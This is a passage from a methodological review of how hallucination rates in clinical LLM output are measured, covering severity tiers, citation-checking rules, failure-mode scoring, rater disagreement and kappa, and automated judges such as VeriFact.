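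A yes-or-no threshold suits some purposes. In *A cross-sectional evaluation of Large Language Model answers to dental questions*, Mysior, Mysior and colleagues (2026) had two dentists label 2,700 answers as harmful or not. The researchers had in mind a service for patients in which a person reviews any flagged answer before the patient sees it. Such a service needs only a flag, and they argue that severity grades would make the labels more subjective without helping anyone decide what to do.

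### The orthodontic audit

Allaf and Ozcan, two orthodontists in Istanbul, designed their September 2026 audit to test whether the usual hallucination rate reflects clinical risk. They wrote 100 questions, 80 of them split evenly among treatment protocols, materials and appliances, measurements and biomechanics, and cases and landmark studies. The other 20 were deliberately misleading. Of the 100 questions, 45 contained an invented detail, such as a bracket system that doesn't exist. Three outside orthodontists rated the questions for relevance and clarity. Five models then answered every question once, without web search, giving 500 responses.

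The audit's tiers depend on what might happen if a clinician acted on the content. An invented treatment protocol could change what happens to the patient. An invented appliance could waste time and money, and an untraceable citation makes the advice harder to check. A response can belong to more than one tier.

| Tier | What it contains | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | Invented protocols, outdated clinical claims, wrong numbers | 65 (13.0%) |
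| Operational | Invented appliances and devices | 98 (19.6%) |
| Epistemic | Unverified citations, findings credited to the wrong person or study | 420 (84.0%) |
| Any of these, or an unsourced number | | 449 (89.8%) |

The overall rate is therefore about seven times the clinical one.

Identifying wrong numbers required human judgment. Software flagged 53 responses that gave figures without a verified source, and both authors rated each one without knowing which model had written it. They judged nine to be wrong, 36 acceptable but unsourced, and eight impossible to settle. Only the nine went into the clinical tier. Counting all 53 as errors would have overstated the number of wrong responses almost sixfold.

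#### Strict and permissive citation rules

Much of the 89.8% depends on how the audit treated citations it failed to check. Software searched for each citation in PubMed and in CrossRef, a registry of scholarly publications. It classed a citation as verified if it found a record, as non-retrievable if the search finished without finding one, and as not assessed if the request failed. Requests failed for 24% to 43% of citations, depending on the model.

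The permissive rule counts non-retrievable and unassessed citations as hallucinations, while the strict rule counts only non-retrievable ones. The strict rule lowers the overall rate from 89.8% to 74.2%. The difference is 78 responses that were counted only because a request from the checking software failed. A complete search would have given a rate between the two, since some of the unassessed citations would probably have turned out to be missing. Rerunning the failed requests would have narrowed the range.

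A non-retrievable citation may still be real, so Allaf and Ozcan looked at the 69 responses in which the software had verified none of the citations. These contained 143 different DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers give to articles, and none existed. This is good evidence that the citations were invented, but it comes from the most suspect responses and covers only citations with a DOI.

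#### The gap between models

| Model | Any hallucination, permissive | Any hallucination, strict | Clinical tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 50% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 64% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 78% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 79% | 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 16% |

The best and worst models differ by 27 percentage points under the permissive rule and by 6 at the clinical tier. Allaf and Ozcan attribute most of the larger gap to citation habits. Llama averaged 10.8 citations per response, and 49% of its citations were non-retrievable. Claude averaged 3.0, and 16% were non-retrievable. Llama was therefore almost certain to include at least one non-retrievable citation in each response, whatever the quality of its clinical advice. A hospital that chose a model by the overall rate would mostly be selecting for fewer and more accurate citations.

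The paper also concludes that the two measures rank the models differently, but the table gives little support for this. The strict rate ranks them in the same order as the clinical tier, and the permissive rate only swaps GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The gap between models shrinks in percentage points because no clinical rate exceeds 16%, which makes a 27-point gap impossible. The gap grows as a ratio, since Llama's overall rate is 1.4 times Claude's and its clinical rate is 1.6 times Claude's.

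The audit was also too small to show whether the models differ at the clinical tier. A test across all five models gave a borderline result (p = 0.040), and no two models differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. In the authors' simulation, 100 questions gave only a 56% chance of detecting a true 6-point difference between two models, and an 80% chance would have required about 130. The authors acknowledge that the result doesn't show that the models are equally safe.

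#### Six definitions of "clinical"

Deciding which errors belong in the clinical tier takes judgement, so Allaf and Ozcan recalculated the tier's rate under six definitions. Each row of the table adds to the definition above it, except the last, which includes everything other than citation errors alone.

| The clinical tier includes | Responses | Rate | Overall rate ÷ clinical rate |
|---|---|---|---|
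| Invented protocols | 57 | 11.4% | 7.9 |
| Outdated clinical claims | 58 | 11.6% | 7.7 |
| Wrong numbers (the published definition) | 65 | 13.0% | 6.9 |
| Invented devices | 124 | 24.8% | 3.6 |
| Any unsourced number | 165 | 33.0% | 2.7 |
| Everything except citation errors alone | 218 | 43.6% | 2.1 |

The overall rate is always at least twice the clinical rate, so the main finding holds. But the ratio depends heavily on the definition, and moving invented devices into the clinical tier nearly doubles the clinical rate. The paper concedes that a clinician who used a non-existent device in place of a suitable one would have made a clinical error. With devices included, the difference between the five models also becomes clearly significant (p < 0.001).

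All six ratios use the permissive rate of 89.8%. Using the strict rate of 74.2% instead lowers the ratio under the published definition from 6.9 to 5.7.

#### Hedging and the ceiling on the clinical rate

A rule for invented protocols accounts for most of the clinical tier. It counted a response if the question contained an invented element of the right kind, the response was at least 500 characters long, and the response contained none of 36 hedging patterns, which are words or phrases that express uncertainty. A detailed description of an invented protocol therefore did not count if it included one of these hedges. Taken literally, the rule would also count a long response that firmly rejected the protocol, if none of its wording matched the list.

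Because this rule excludes most hedged responses from the clinical tier in advance, the audit can't show whether hedging is a sign of safer advice. The difference looks large on questions with an invented detail, where 1 of 50 hedged responses was in the clinical tier, compared with 59 of 175 unhedged ones. To address the problem, the audit repeated the comparison with the seven wrong numbers that were graded without regard to hedging. One was among 57 hedged responses and six were among 443 unhedged ones. These rates are similar, but seven errors are too few to settle the question.

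Hedging also affects the comparison between models. On the questions with an invented detail, Claude hedged in 42% of its responses and Llama in 9%, so the rule was more likely to excuse Claude's errors. When the authors ignored hedging, the clinical rate rose only from 13.0% to 14.4%, but the difference between models was no longer significant (p = 0.406). Part of Claude's small lead may therefore reflect its hedging more than the quality of its advice.

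The same rule also limits the clinical rate. Only 65 responses met the conditions on question and length, the number five models would give to 13 questions. Invented protocols could therefore make up at most about 13% of all 500 responses, and 57 of the 65 were counted as invented protocols. The 13.0% clinical rate depends partly on how many questions of this kind the benchmark included. With twice as many, the same models would probably have had a much higher rate.

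The authors added the tiers after their primary analysis and assigned each type of error to a tier in advance instead of assessing every response. No outside clinician rated how serious any individual response was. The authors consider the 13.0% provisional until clinicians have rated the severity of each response without knowing which model wrote it.

### Failure mode analysis

The audit's tiers depend only on what could happen if someone acted on an error. In failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), a method from engineering, a team lists the ways a process can fail. The team scores each of these failure modes for severity, how often it occurs, and how likely someone is to notice it (detectability).

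*Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to clinical summaries written by LLMs. A panel of eight experts listed 14 failure modes and set a five-point scale for each of the three scores. Reviewers then applied the framework to 36 discharge summaries that GPT-OSS 120B, an open model, had written from the real records of four patients at the Geneva University Hospitals.

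*Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, a study of how a Sri Lankan hospital dispenses medicines, used a severity scale for failures from the Canadian branch of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices. A failure scores 1 if nobody notices it and it has no effect, 2 if it is a nuisance but causes no injury or extra care, and 3 if it may put the patient in hospital or prolong a stay.

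The standard way to combine the scores is to multiply them, as Färlin-Helin, Narsakka and colleagues (2026) explain in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*:

risk priority number = occurrence × severity × detectability

A high detectability score means the failure is hard to detect. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) uses the term "lack of detectability" to avoid confusion. One of its examples scores 3 for occurrence, 8 for severity and 10 for lack of detectability, which multiply to 240. The failure is fairly rare, but it ranks high because it is serious and likely to go unnoticed.

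Detectability is a useful addition when grading generated text, since plausible errors are easy to miss. The harm grid that Asgari and colleagues used doesn't include it. But detectability depends on the reader. A doctor who saw the patient an hour ago may notice an invented allergy at once, while a colleague who reads the summary a month later probably won't.

Multiplying the scores can hide large differences between errors. On five-point scales, a trivial error in nearly every summary (5 × 1 × 3) and a potentially fatal one in almost none (1 × 5 × 3) both score 15. Multiplication also gives a severity of 4 twice the weight of a severity of 2, although the scores are ranks and show only that 4 is worse.

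Some newer versions consider severity first. *Application of an updated severity-based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* compared multiplication with a rule that emphasises severity and assigns each failure a priority level for action. Both methods identified the same highest-risk failures, but multiplication also selected some lower-priority ones. The newer rule seemed less sensitive to differences in how people scored the failures. It may therefore help by producing a shorter, more stable list of problems to fix, rather than by finding dangers that multiplication misses.

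The validation results for the framework from Bednarczyk and colleagues are encouraging but limited. Reviewers worked independently in two rounds, and their agreement improved in the second, reaching "moderate-to-substantial" for identifying failure modes and "good" for scoring severity and detectability. They also gave the framework 79.2 out of 100 on an adapted version of a standard usability questionnaire. The 36 summaries covered only four patients, so some of the improvement may have come from familiarity with the same histories. Agreement and ease of use don't show that the failures with the highest scores are the ones that would harm patients.

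*Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a scoping review, found that only six of the studies it covered (20%) analysed failures, and only one examined risks to patient safety.

### Scoring risky language

Failure mode analysis needs experts to read the output. Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposes an automatic score based on words and phrases that could lead to harm if a patient acted on them. The categories include instructions to start or stop a treatment, doses, warnings against a drug, advice on how urgently to seek care, and mentions of high-risk medicines such as insulin. Doshi set a weight for each phrase by hand, so that discouraging a patient from seeking care counts for more than a general mention of urgency. The formula is:

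risk score = sum of the weights of the phrases present ÷ (1 + log(1 + length in tokens))

A token is a word or part of a word. If a 100-token answer contains phrases with weights of 1 and 2, it scores 3 ÷ 5.6, or about 0.53, using natural logarithms. An answer four times as long with the same phrases scores 0.43. The correction for length is therefore weak, and a long answer with risky phrases throughout will still score much higher than a short one.

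Doshi tested three small FLAN-T5 models with 200 invented patient questions, such as whether to take extra medication for a blood pressure of 170/100. The largest model told patients to seek urgent care or made other statements about urgency in 33.5% of answers, compared with 0.5% for the smallest. It gave treatment instructions in 31.0% of answers, compared with 13.5% for the smallest. Scores also rose when the prompt invited advice on managing the condition.

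The score's main weakness is that it doesn't account for whether the advice is correct. In one question, a patient who has had chest tightness and shortness of breath for several hours asks whether to wait at home. Sending this patient to an emergency department is sensible but raises the score. Doshi acknowledges that the method doesn't detect hallucinations. It could help reviewers decide which answers to read first, but it can't replace a hallucination rate.

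A second measure compares the wording of the question and the answer to find answers that are both risky and off-topic. It still doesn't test whether an answer is supported, because an answer can stay on topic and give the wrong dose.

### The case against weighting

Severity grades are predictions of harm, and experts can disagree about them even when they agree about the facts. In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, Gandini, Lindskog and colleagues (2026) asked five experts to rate five chatbots' answers to ten questions about bone stress injuries. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.84 for accuracy but 0.29 for potential harm. The researchers explain that harm depends on context and on each expert's clinical judgement. The rating scale may also have contributed. It ran from "very poor" to "excellent"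 even for harm, so an expert who took a 5 to mean "very harmful" would have scored the answers the wrong way round.

By contrast, the two dentists in the study by Mysior and colleagues agreed better on harm (a kappa of 0.72) than on hallucination (0.39). They had a written guide, met beforehand to align their standards and chose between only two options. Harm can therefore be easier to agree on than hallucination when raters share a clear definition, although two colleagues may also share blind spots.

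Small disagreements about severity can change a count of facts above a threshold. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a clinician graded 20 facts that two language models had already graded as critical, supporting or peripheral. The grades matched for 14 facts and never differed by more than one level. But the models graded seven facts as critical and the clinician only four, so using the clinician's grades would reduce a count of critical facts by 43%. With MED-OMIT's weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the total would fall by only about 10%, from 11.1 to 10.0. The weighted score is more stable here because a fact moved down one level still counts, but with a lower weight.

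It can also be unclear whether a severity scale is too harsh or too lenient. *One note in three* (2026), which examined three AI products that write clinical notes, compared its severity grades with two people's judgements. The author reviewed a sample of 20 findings and rated four as more severe than their assigned grades and none as less severe. An independent clinician reviewed another sample of 12 and rated three as less severe and none as more severe. The paper therefore makes no claim about which way its grades err.

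A weighted score can also miss serious errors. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models insert one error into each of a set of medical answers, then scored both versions with the marking criteria of existing benchmarks. These included HealthBench, for which clinicians wrote separate criteria for each question. The most common result was a tie. With ties counted as half a win, the original answer beat the altered one on HealthBench about 60% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Wrong doses were among the errors the criteria detected least well, although the clinicians who reviewed a sample agreed strongly that these could change a patient's care. Increasing the weights wouldn't help, because no criterion covered the error.

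Weights also contain value judgements that a single total hides. The NOHARM weights, for example, don't show how many mild errors a patient would accept to avoid one severe one, and a patient, a doctor and a hospital's lawyer might all give different answers.

Severity scales can differ widely in how they rank citation errors. Allaf and Ozcan put untraceable citations in their lowest tier. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a study of errors in general-purpose models, would put an invented reference near the top of its scale, which goes up to 4. Even a minor fabrication scores 3.5 on that scale, while a wrong claim that a typical reader would rely on scores 2.0.

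There are good arguments for grading invented citations above the audit's lowest tier. An invented citation gives the reader no real source to check the advice against, which matters most when the advice is wrong, and it can make weak advice look well supported. Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, assessed 117 of the altered answers from Farrow and colleagues, with two reviewers for each. In 69% of cases, the two reviewers agreed on whether the error could change diagnosis or management. Agreement rose to 84% without four types of error, including invented evidence. Farrow and colleagues explain that invented evidence affects the reader's confidence rather than the decision itself, so a question about changes in management captures its effect poorly.

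Allaf and Ozcan accept that a reader who cares more about traceability would order the tiers differently. They published a separate count for each tier, so such a reader can work out how a different order would change the rates. Moving the whole epistemic tier into the clinical one would raise the clinical rate from 13% to at least 84% under the permissive citation rule.

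## Clinician raters and their disagreements

A rater has to notice an error before anyone can grade its severity. Raters sometimes overlook real hallucinations and sometimes flag sentences that are supported. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinations that a rater flags, and specificity is the share of supported sentences that the rater does not flag.

Suppose 1.5% of sentences contain a hallucination, and a rater has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. Among 10,000 sentences, 150 contain a hallucination and 9,850 don't. The rater correctly flags 120 of the 150 and wrongly flags 197 of the 9,850. The observed rate is 317 in 10,000, or 3.2%, which is more than twice the true rate, and 62% of the flags are false.

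False alarms dominate here because supported sentences are much more common than hallucinations. This rater's observed rate is too high when the true rate is below about 9% and too low when it is above. If half of all sentences contained a hallucination, the rater would report 41%.

### Correcting for imperfect raters

The observed rate combines the errors that raters catch with their false alarms:

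observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0317 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.98 − 1), which returns the original 1.5%. But when errors are rare, the result depends heavily on the rater's assumed specificity. If specificity were 99%, the same observed rate would imply a true rate of 2.7%. At 97% it would imply 0.2%, and at 96% the formula gives a negative number. Sensitivity matters much less, since values of 70% and 90% would give 1.7% and 1.3%.

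Specificity is hard to measure precisely enough to correct a rate reliably. If a rater checked 1,000 sentences known to be correct and flagged 20, the 95% confidence interval for specificity would run from about 97.1% to 98.9%. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.6%.

To measure raters' sensitivity, researchers can give them text with known errors and count how many they catch. The count depends partly on the kind of error. *Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025) tested 142 trainee general practitioners (GPs) on hallucinations from ChatGPT-4o, including correct answers with flawed explanations, which a rater who checks only the final answer will miss.

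Other experiments have measured how deliberate errors affect clinicians' decisions. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions given to one group, which then scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, although all the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found a similar effect in 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve them.

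Both trials suggest that readers accept some plausible errors, but a diagnostic score can't be converted into a share of errors missed. Raters probably catch more errors than the participants did, because raters are looking for mistakes while the participants were trying to solve a case. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of clinicians working with LLMs and found that documentation quality improved but factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%. That range also doesn't measure the share of errors that clinicians overlooked, so the 80% in the example above is only an illustration.

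### From recruitment to the label

*Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022) describes each step of its rating protocol. Five GPs listened to 57 mock consultations and checked five notes for each. Four of the notes came from summarisation models that are now long out of date, and the doctor in the consultation wrote the fifth.

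Raters' clinical training affects the kinds of mistakes they make. Someone without it may flag a correct medical term as unsupported, while a doctor may accept a plausible statement without checking it. Doctors also disagree with one another. When five GPs checked the same doctor's note, two found no incorrect statements and the others found one, two and three. The lead clinician, who supervised the study, found none, and considered some of the flagged words normal inferences for a doctor to record, even though the patient hadn't said them.

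Training can bring such counts closer together. The lead clinician took each GP through a practice note, and the researchers then watched each GP work in weekly screen-sharing sessions. In the checklist study by Savkov and colleagues, three raters completed two practice tasks and met to settle every disagreement. Such meetings make raters more consistent, but the rate may rise or fall depending on whose view prevails.

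Written instructions settle many borderline cases. If a note stated that there was no blood in the stool but the patient had seen streaks of blood on wiping, Moramarco's raters had to record one incorrect statement and one omission. If a note gave the wrong number of days, they recorded only an incorrect statement.

*Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026) found that unclear instructions lead raters to disagree. In this Belgian study, 31 clinicians, including GPs, hospital specialists and two non-physicians, checked GPT-4o's summaries of 30 discharge letters. The raters interpreted an instruction in the model's prompt, "show temporary medication", in different ways. One letter listed vitamin D on admission but not at discharge. The summary called it "unchanged", which some raters considered a hallucination.

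The medication section had the highest hallucination rate, at 7.8% of answers compared with 3.1% across all content questions. Most of these hallucinations were about whether a drug had been started, stopped or changed, rather than which drug it was. A clear rule for such cases could have changed the rate considerably, even with the same summaries.

#### Blinding and human-written controls

Raters who know that a model wrote a text may look harder for mistakes, which would raise the reported rate. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies that used human evaluators. Only 41 (29%) reported hiding the source of the text from the evaluators. Another 20 (14%) did not hide it, and 80 (56%) did not report whether they had.

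Moramarco and colleagues didn't tell the GPs that one note in each set was human-written. The GPs found an average of 1.3 incorrect statements in the doctors' notes and 3.9 in the generated ones, or roughly 8% and 18% of sentences based on average note lengths. The 8% is a useful baseline because it combines the doctors' real errors with the raters' false alarms. The lead clinician reviewed two of the doctors' notes, confirming two errors in one and finding none in the other. The note with errors said the patient's wife and children were vomiting, when only one child had been.

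#### Access to the source

A rater who sees only part of the source may flag a statement that the missing part supports. Savkov's raters first judged notes against a checklist of facts from the consultation, then listened to the recording and could change their answers. On average, each rater changed 35 of 904 answers (3.9%), about 30 from incorrect to correct and five in the other direction. Hearing the recording lowered the share of items marked incorrect by about 2.7 percentage points. This is a small correction for a model with many errors, but it is larger than the entire 1.47% rate that Asgari and colleagues reported.

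Time limits matter for the same reason. A rater can read a short case description in full, but may have to search or skim a record that covers years of care.

#### Tools for marking errors

Software can make checking easier, but it can also influence what raters flag. The GPs in Moramarco's study corrected each note in an editor that tracked their changes, then copied the changed passages into lists of incorrect statements and omissions. Having to correct the note probably made them read it closely, but it may also have encouraged them to flag acceptable wording that they would have written differently.

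In Deschepper's study, raters only had to answer "yes" if they considered an item correct, but if they answered "no" they also had to choose the type of error and mark the passage. The extra work may have discouraged raters from reporting minor problems. Many raters also didn't mark errors as instructed, despite a manual, a demonstration and a question-and-answer session, so their explanations were too inconsistent to analyse.

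### Two raters and an adjudicator

Each rater catches some errors that the other misses, so the count depends on whether it includes errors that either rater flags or only those that both flag. If each rater independently catches 70% of errors, both miss 30% × 30%, or 9%, so the first method counts 91% of errors. The second counts 70% × 70%, or 49%, which is little more than half as many.

Two raters are unlikely to miss hallucinations fully independently, because some are harder to spot than others. Suppose half the hallucinations are obvious and every rater catches them, while each rater has only a 40% chance of catching each of the rest. Each rater still catches 70% overall, but either-rater counting includes 82% of the hallucinations and both-rater counting includes 58%. A second rater adds less than if the misses were independent, because both raters tend to miss the same difficult hallucinations.

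False alarms make the choice of rule even more important. The table uses the earlier example of 10,000 sentences with 150 hallucinations, with an assumed sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 98% for each rater.

| What counts as a hallucination | Real ones counted | False alarms counted | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater's flags | 120 | 197 | 3.2% |
| Flags from either of two raters | 144 | 390 | 5.3% |
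| Flags from both raters | 96 | 4 | 1.0% |
| Flags from both, plus disputed flags that a perfect adjudicator accepts | 144 | 4 | 1.5% |

Adjudication brings the rate close to the truth in this example, but only because the adjudicator is never wrong. The two raters disagree about 386 supported sentences. If the adjudicator wrongly called one in ten of them hallucinations, the rate would rise to 1.9%. An adjudicator who sees only the disputed sentences also can't find the six hallucinations that both raters missed.

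Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) used a protocol of this kind in *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*. Seven LLMs suggested diagnoses for 67 difficult cases with gastrointestinal symptoms. Each model answered every case four times, which gave 1,876 responses. Two independent groups, with four physicians between them, compared every response with the patient's record and looked for invented details such as symptoms, test results or past medication. The groups disagreed about 81 responses, which two other physicians settled by discussion.

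In the final count, 685 responses (36.5%) contained a hallucination, with rates from 21.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. If the discussion changed only disputed labels, the overall rate would have been between 32% and 37% counting only responses that both groups flagged, and between 37% and 41% counting those that either group flagged. The choice of rule therefore matters little here, because there were few disputes compared with hallucinations.

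### Why rare errors lower kappa

Cohen's kappa compares how often two raters agree with how often they would agree if each made the same number of flags but placed them at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters read the same 1,000 sentences. Each flags 15, and 8 of the flags are on the same sentences.

| | B flags | B doesn't flag | Total |
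|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| A doesn't flag | 7 | 978 | 985 |
| Total | 15 | 985 | 1,000 |

The raters agree on 986 sentences, or 98.6%. By chance, they would agree on 97.045%, which is the sum of 0.015 × 0.015 (both flag a sentence) and 0.985 × 0.985 (neither flags it). Kappa is therefore (98.6 − 97.045) ÷ (100 − 97.045), or about 0.53.

If each rater had flagged half of the sentences, with the same 14 disagreements, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.97. The raw agreement is identical in both cases, but kappa is lower when flags are rare because chance alone produces nearly complete agreement on the unflagged sentences. Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox, and it means kappas from studies with very different error rates aren't directly comparable.

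Raw agreement is still a worse guide to rare errors than kappa. If the two raters never flagged the same sentence, they would agree on 97% of sentences, but kappa would be slightly below zero. When errors are rare, kappa is close to the share of one rater's flagged sentences that the other also flagged, here 8 of 15. For a hallucination rate, this overlap is more informative than agreement on hundreds of sentences that neither rater flagged.

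The overlap can also be used to roughly estimate how many errors both raters missed. If all the flags are right and the raters work independently, each catches an estimated 53% of the errors (8 of 15). The total would then be 15 × 15 ÷ 8, or about 28. The raters found 22 between them, so both would have missed about 6. False alarms would make this estimate too high, while errors that are hard for everyone to spot would make it too low.

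### Agreement in the published studies

The two groups of physicians in the gastrointestinal study agreed on 95.7% of responses (all but 81 of 1,876), with an unusually high kappa of 0.906. The kappa was this high partly because hallucinations were common. If each group had flagged only 5% of responses, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.55.

Their task was also relatively simple. The case records averaged only 575 tokens, so raters could compare a response with the whole source, and they only had to agree on whether it contained any fabrication. If one group noticed an invented symptom and the other an invented test result in the same response, this still counted as agreement. The kappa therefore supports the response-level rate of 36.5%, but not a count of individual hallucinations.

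Deschepper's 31 clinicians agreed much less. The median kappa across all pairs of raters was 0.36, ranging from 0.07 to 0.56. This includes questions about layout, such as whether a section was present, which nearly always got a "yes". For the hallucination label, Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was 0.235. With that kappa and an average hallucination rate of 3.1%, if one clinician called an item a hallucination, another picked at random would have done so only about a quarter of the time (0.031 + 0.235 × 0.969 = 0.26).

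The same study reports an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.945, which suggests excellent reliability. Deschepper explains the gap between the ICC and kappa partly by the large number of "yes" answers, which lower kappa but can leave the ICC high. Averaging seems to explain most of it. If r is the reliability of one rater, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

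reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.36 and 31 raters, the result is 0.95, almost exactly the published ICC. For content questions alone, Fleiss' kappa for "yes" answers was 0.24, which gives 0.91 and also matches the published ICC of 0.908. The high figures therefore seem to describe the average opinion of 31 clinicians. Few studies have the resources for that many raters, and with two raters and r = 0.24, the reliability would be only 0.39.

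Raters can also agree on the number of errors but disagree about which ones they are. Moramarco and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but also works for counts and for several raters. Alpha was 0.54 for the number of incorrect statements, below the 0.667 they cite as the lowest acceptable value, and ranged from 0.30 to 0.72 between pairs of GPs. The overlap between the words the GPs had marked was lower still, at 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. Savkov's raters agreed almost perfectly on the number of missing facts, but their alpha for which facts were missing was only 0.74.

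#### Comparing two texts instead of counting errors

In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) asked senior doctors which of two versions of the hospital course was better for each of 100 admissions to NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York. The hospital course is the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay. The patient's doctors had written one version, and an LLM tool built into the record system had written the other.

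Junior doctors (residents) first edited both versions, with ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to improve each text. Eight senior doctors (attending physicians) then compared the edited versions. Two of them assessed each pair, which gave 200 comparisons. Neither group was told who had written the versions.

The attendings judged that the doctors' version had fewer confabulations (hallucinations and other wrong entries) in 52 of 200 comparisons (26%). They favoured the LLM's version in 19 (9.5%) and saw no difference in 129 (64.5%). The difference was slight in 43 of the 52 comparisons that favoured the doctors.

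These results can't be converted into a hallucination rate, because comparing no errors with one could produce the same answer as comparing five with six. The results do suggest that residents who were short on time left more errors in the LLM's text than in the doctors', though Small and colleagues acknowledge that the time limits may have increased the number of errors.

The attendings often disagreed. They judged four aspects of quality on a five-point scale, and the two who saw the same pair gave identical answers in only 26% to 47% of cases, depending on the aspect. For confabulations, they agreed no more often than the roughly 47% expected by chance, given the mix of answers. Their answers were within one point of each other in 63% to 88% of cases.

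Imperfect blinding could favour the doctors' text, whereas random disagreement would only make a difference between the two versions harder to detect. Small and colleagues note that raters may have recognised the LLM's style. The attendings attributed many of its confabulations to awkward language as well as to events in the wrong order. If some of them counted clumsy phrasing as an inaccuracy, the LLM's disadvantage would partly reflect its style.

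The table lists the main agreement figures, which use different statistics and so don't form a ranking.

| Study | What raters judged | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moramarco and colleagues | Number of incorrect statements in a note | 5 GPs | Alpha 0.54 |
| Savkov and colleagues | Whether each item in a note was correct | 3 clinicians | Alpha 0.67 |
| Yang and colleagues | Whether a response contained any fabrication | 2 groups of physicians | Kappa 0.906 |
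| Deschepper | Whether an item was a hallucination | 31 clinicians | Fleiss' kappa 0.235 |
| Small and colleagues | Which of two texts was better | 2 attendings per pair | 26% to 47% identical answers |

### What the QUEST framework asks of raters

After reviewing 142 studies, Tam and colleagues proposed a standard procedure called QUEST, an acronym of the five areas evaluators should cover: quality of information, the model's understanding, its expression style, safety, and users' trust. Hallucinations come under safety, while accuracy comes under quality, so evaluators need clear instructions on where to record a false statement.

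For clinical uses, QUEST recommends six evaluators and at least 130 outputs. The studies of clinical decision support that Tam and colleagues reviewed used a median of two evaluators. Tam and colleagues also recommend choosing evaluators who resemble the people who will use the system, giving them training and written guidelines, and hiding from them whether a person or a model wrote each text.

The evaluators then rate the outputs and measure their agreement. If agreement is too low, a panel of experts helps resolve the differences, the team revises the guidelines and retrains the evaluators, and they rate the outputs again. This continues until they reach consensus, for example a kappa of at least 0.7. The final score is the mean or median of their ratings. For a yes-or-no label, the median is the majority view, so an error that only two of six evaluators notice counts as zero, while the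 mean counts it as one third.

A threshold of 0.7 is difficult to apply to rare errors. In the example with 1,000 sentences and 15 flags per rater, the raters would need to flag 11 of the same sentences to reach it. One of Tam and colleagues' worked examples, on summaries of emergency department notes, begins with a trial round of ten outputs. If these were as long as the notes in Asgari's study and had the same hallucination rate, they would contain about four hallucinated sentences in total, so one missed sentence could decide whether the evaluators passed.

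Repeated rounds can also raise kappa without making the labels more accurate. Evaluators may learn to flag and overlook the same things, particularly if they rate the same outputs again. Publishing kappa from both the first and last rounds would show how much agreement came from the discussions. Adding known errors to the trial outputs would give evaluators more to agree or disagree about and let the team measure their sensitivity.

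## Automated judges

Using a language model as a judge instead of human raters is attractive mainly because it saves time. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) tested their judge by having 25 clinicians compare short statements with hospital records. The clinicians spent 1,618 hours on this, or about two and a half minutes per label. No hospital could have clinicians check every summary its software writes this way.

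### From a summary to a rate

Most judges of long clinical text, such as Stanford's VeriFact, work in four steps. One summary VeriFact checked described a 77-year-old man with acute cholangitis, an infection of the bile ducts.

1. **Extract claims.** Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, split the summary into 30 claims. One was "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock."
2. **Retrieve evidence.** The software had already split the patient's record into single facts. It searched them for those closest to the claim and found nursing notes that gave a procedure as the reason for the intubation.
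3. **Ask for a verdict.** Llama read the claim with the retrieved facts and chose one of three labels. "Supported" means that the record fully supports the claim, "Not Supported" that it contradicts the claim or supports only part of it, and "Not Addressed" that it doesn't mention the matter. The intubation claim was "Not Supported".
4. **Aggregate.** The summary had 27 supported claims, two that were "Not Supported" and one that was "Not Addressed".

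The hallucination rate for this summary is 10% if both negative labels count, and 3% if only "Not Addressed" does.

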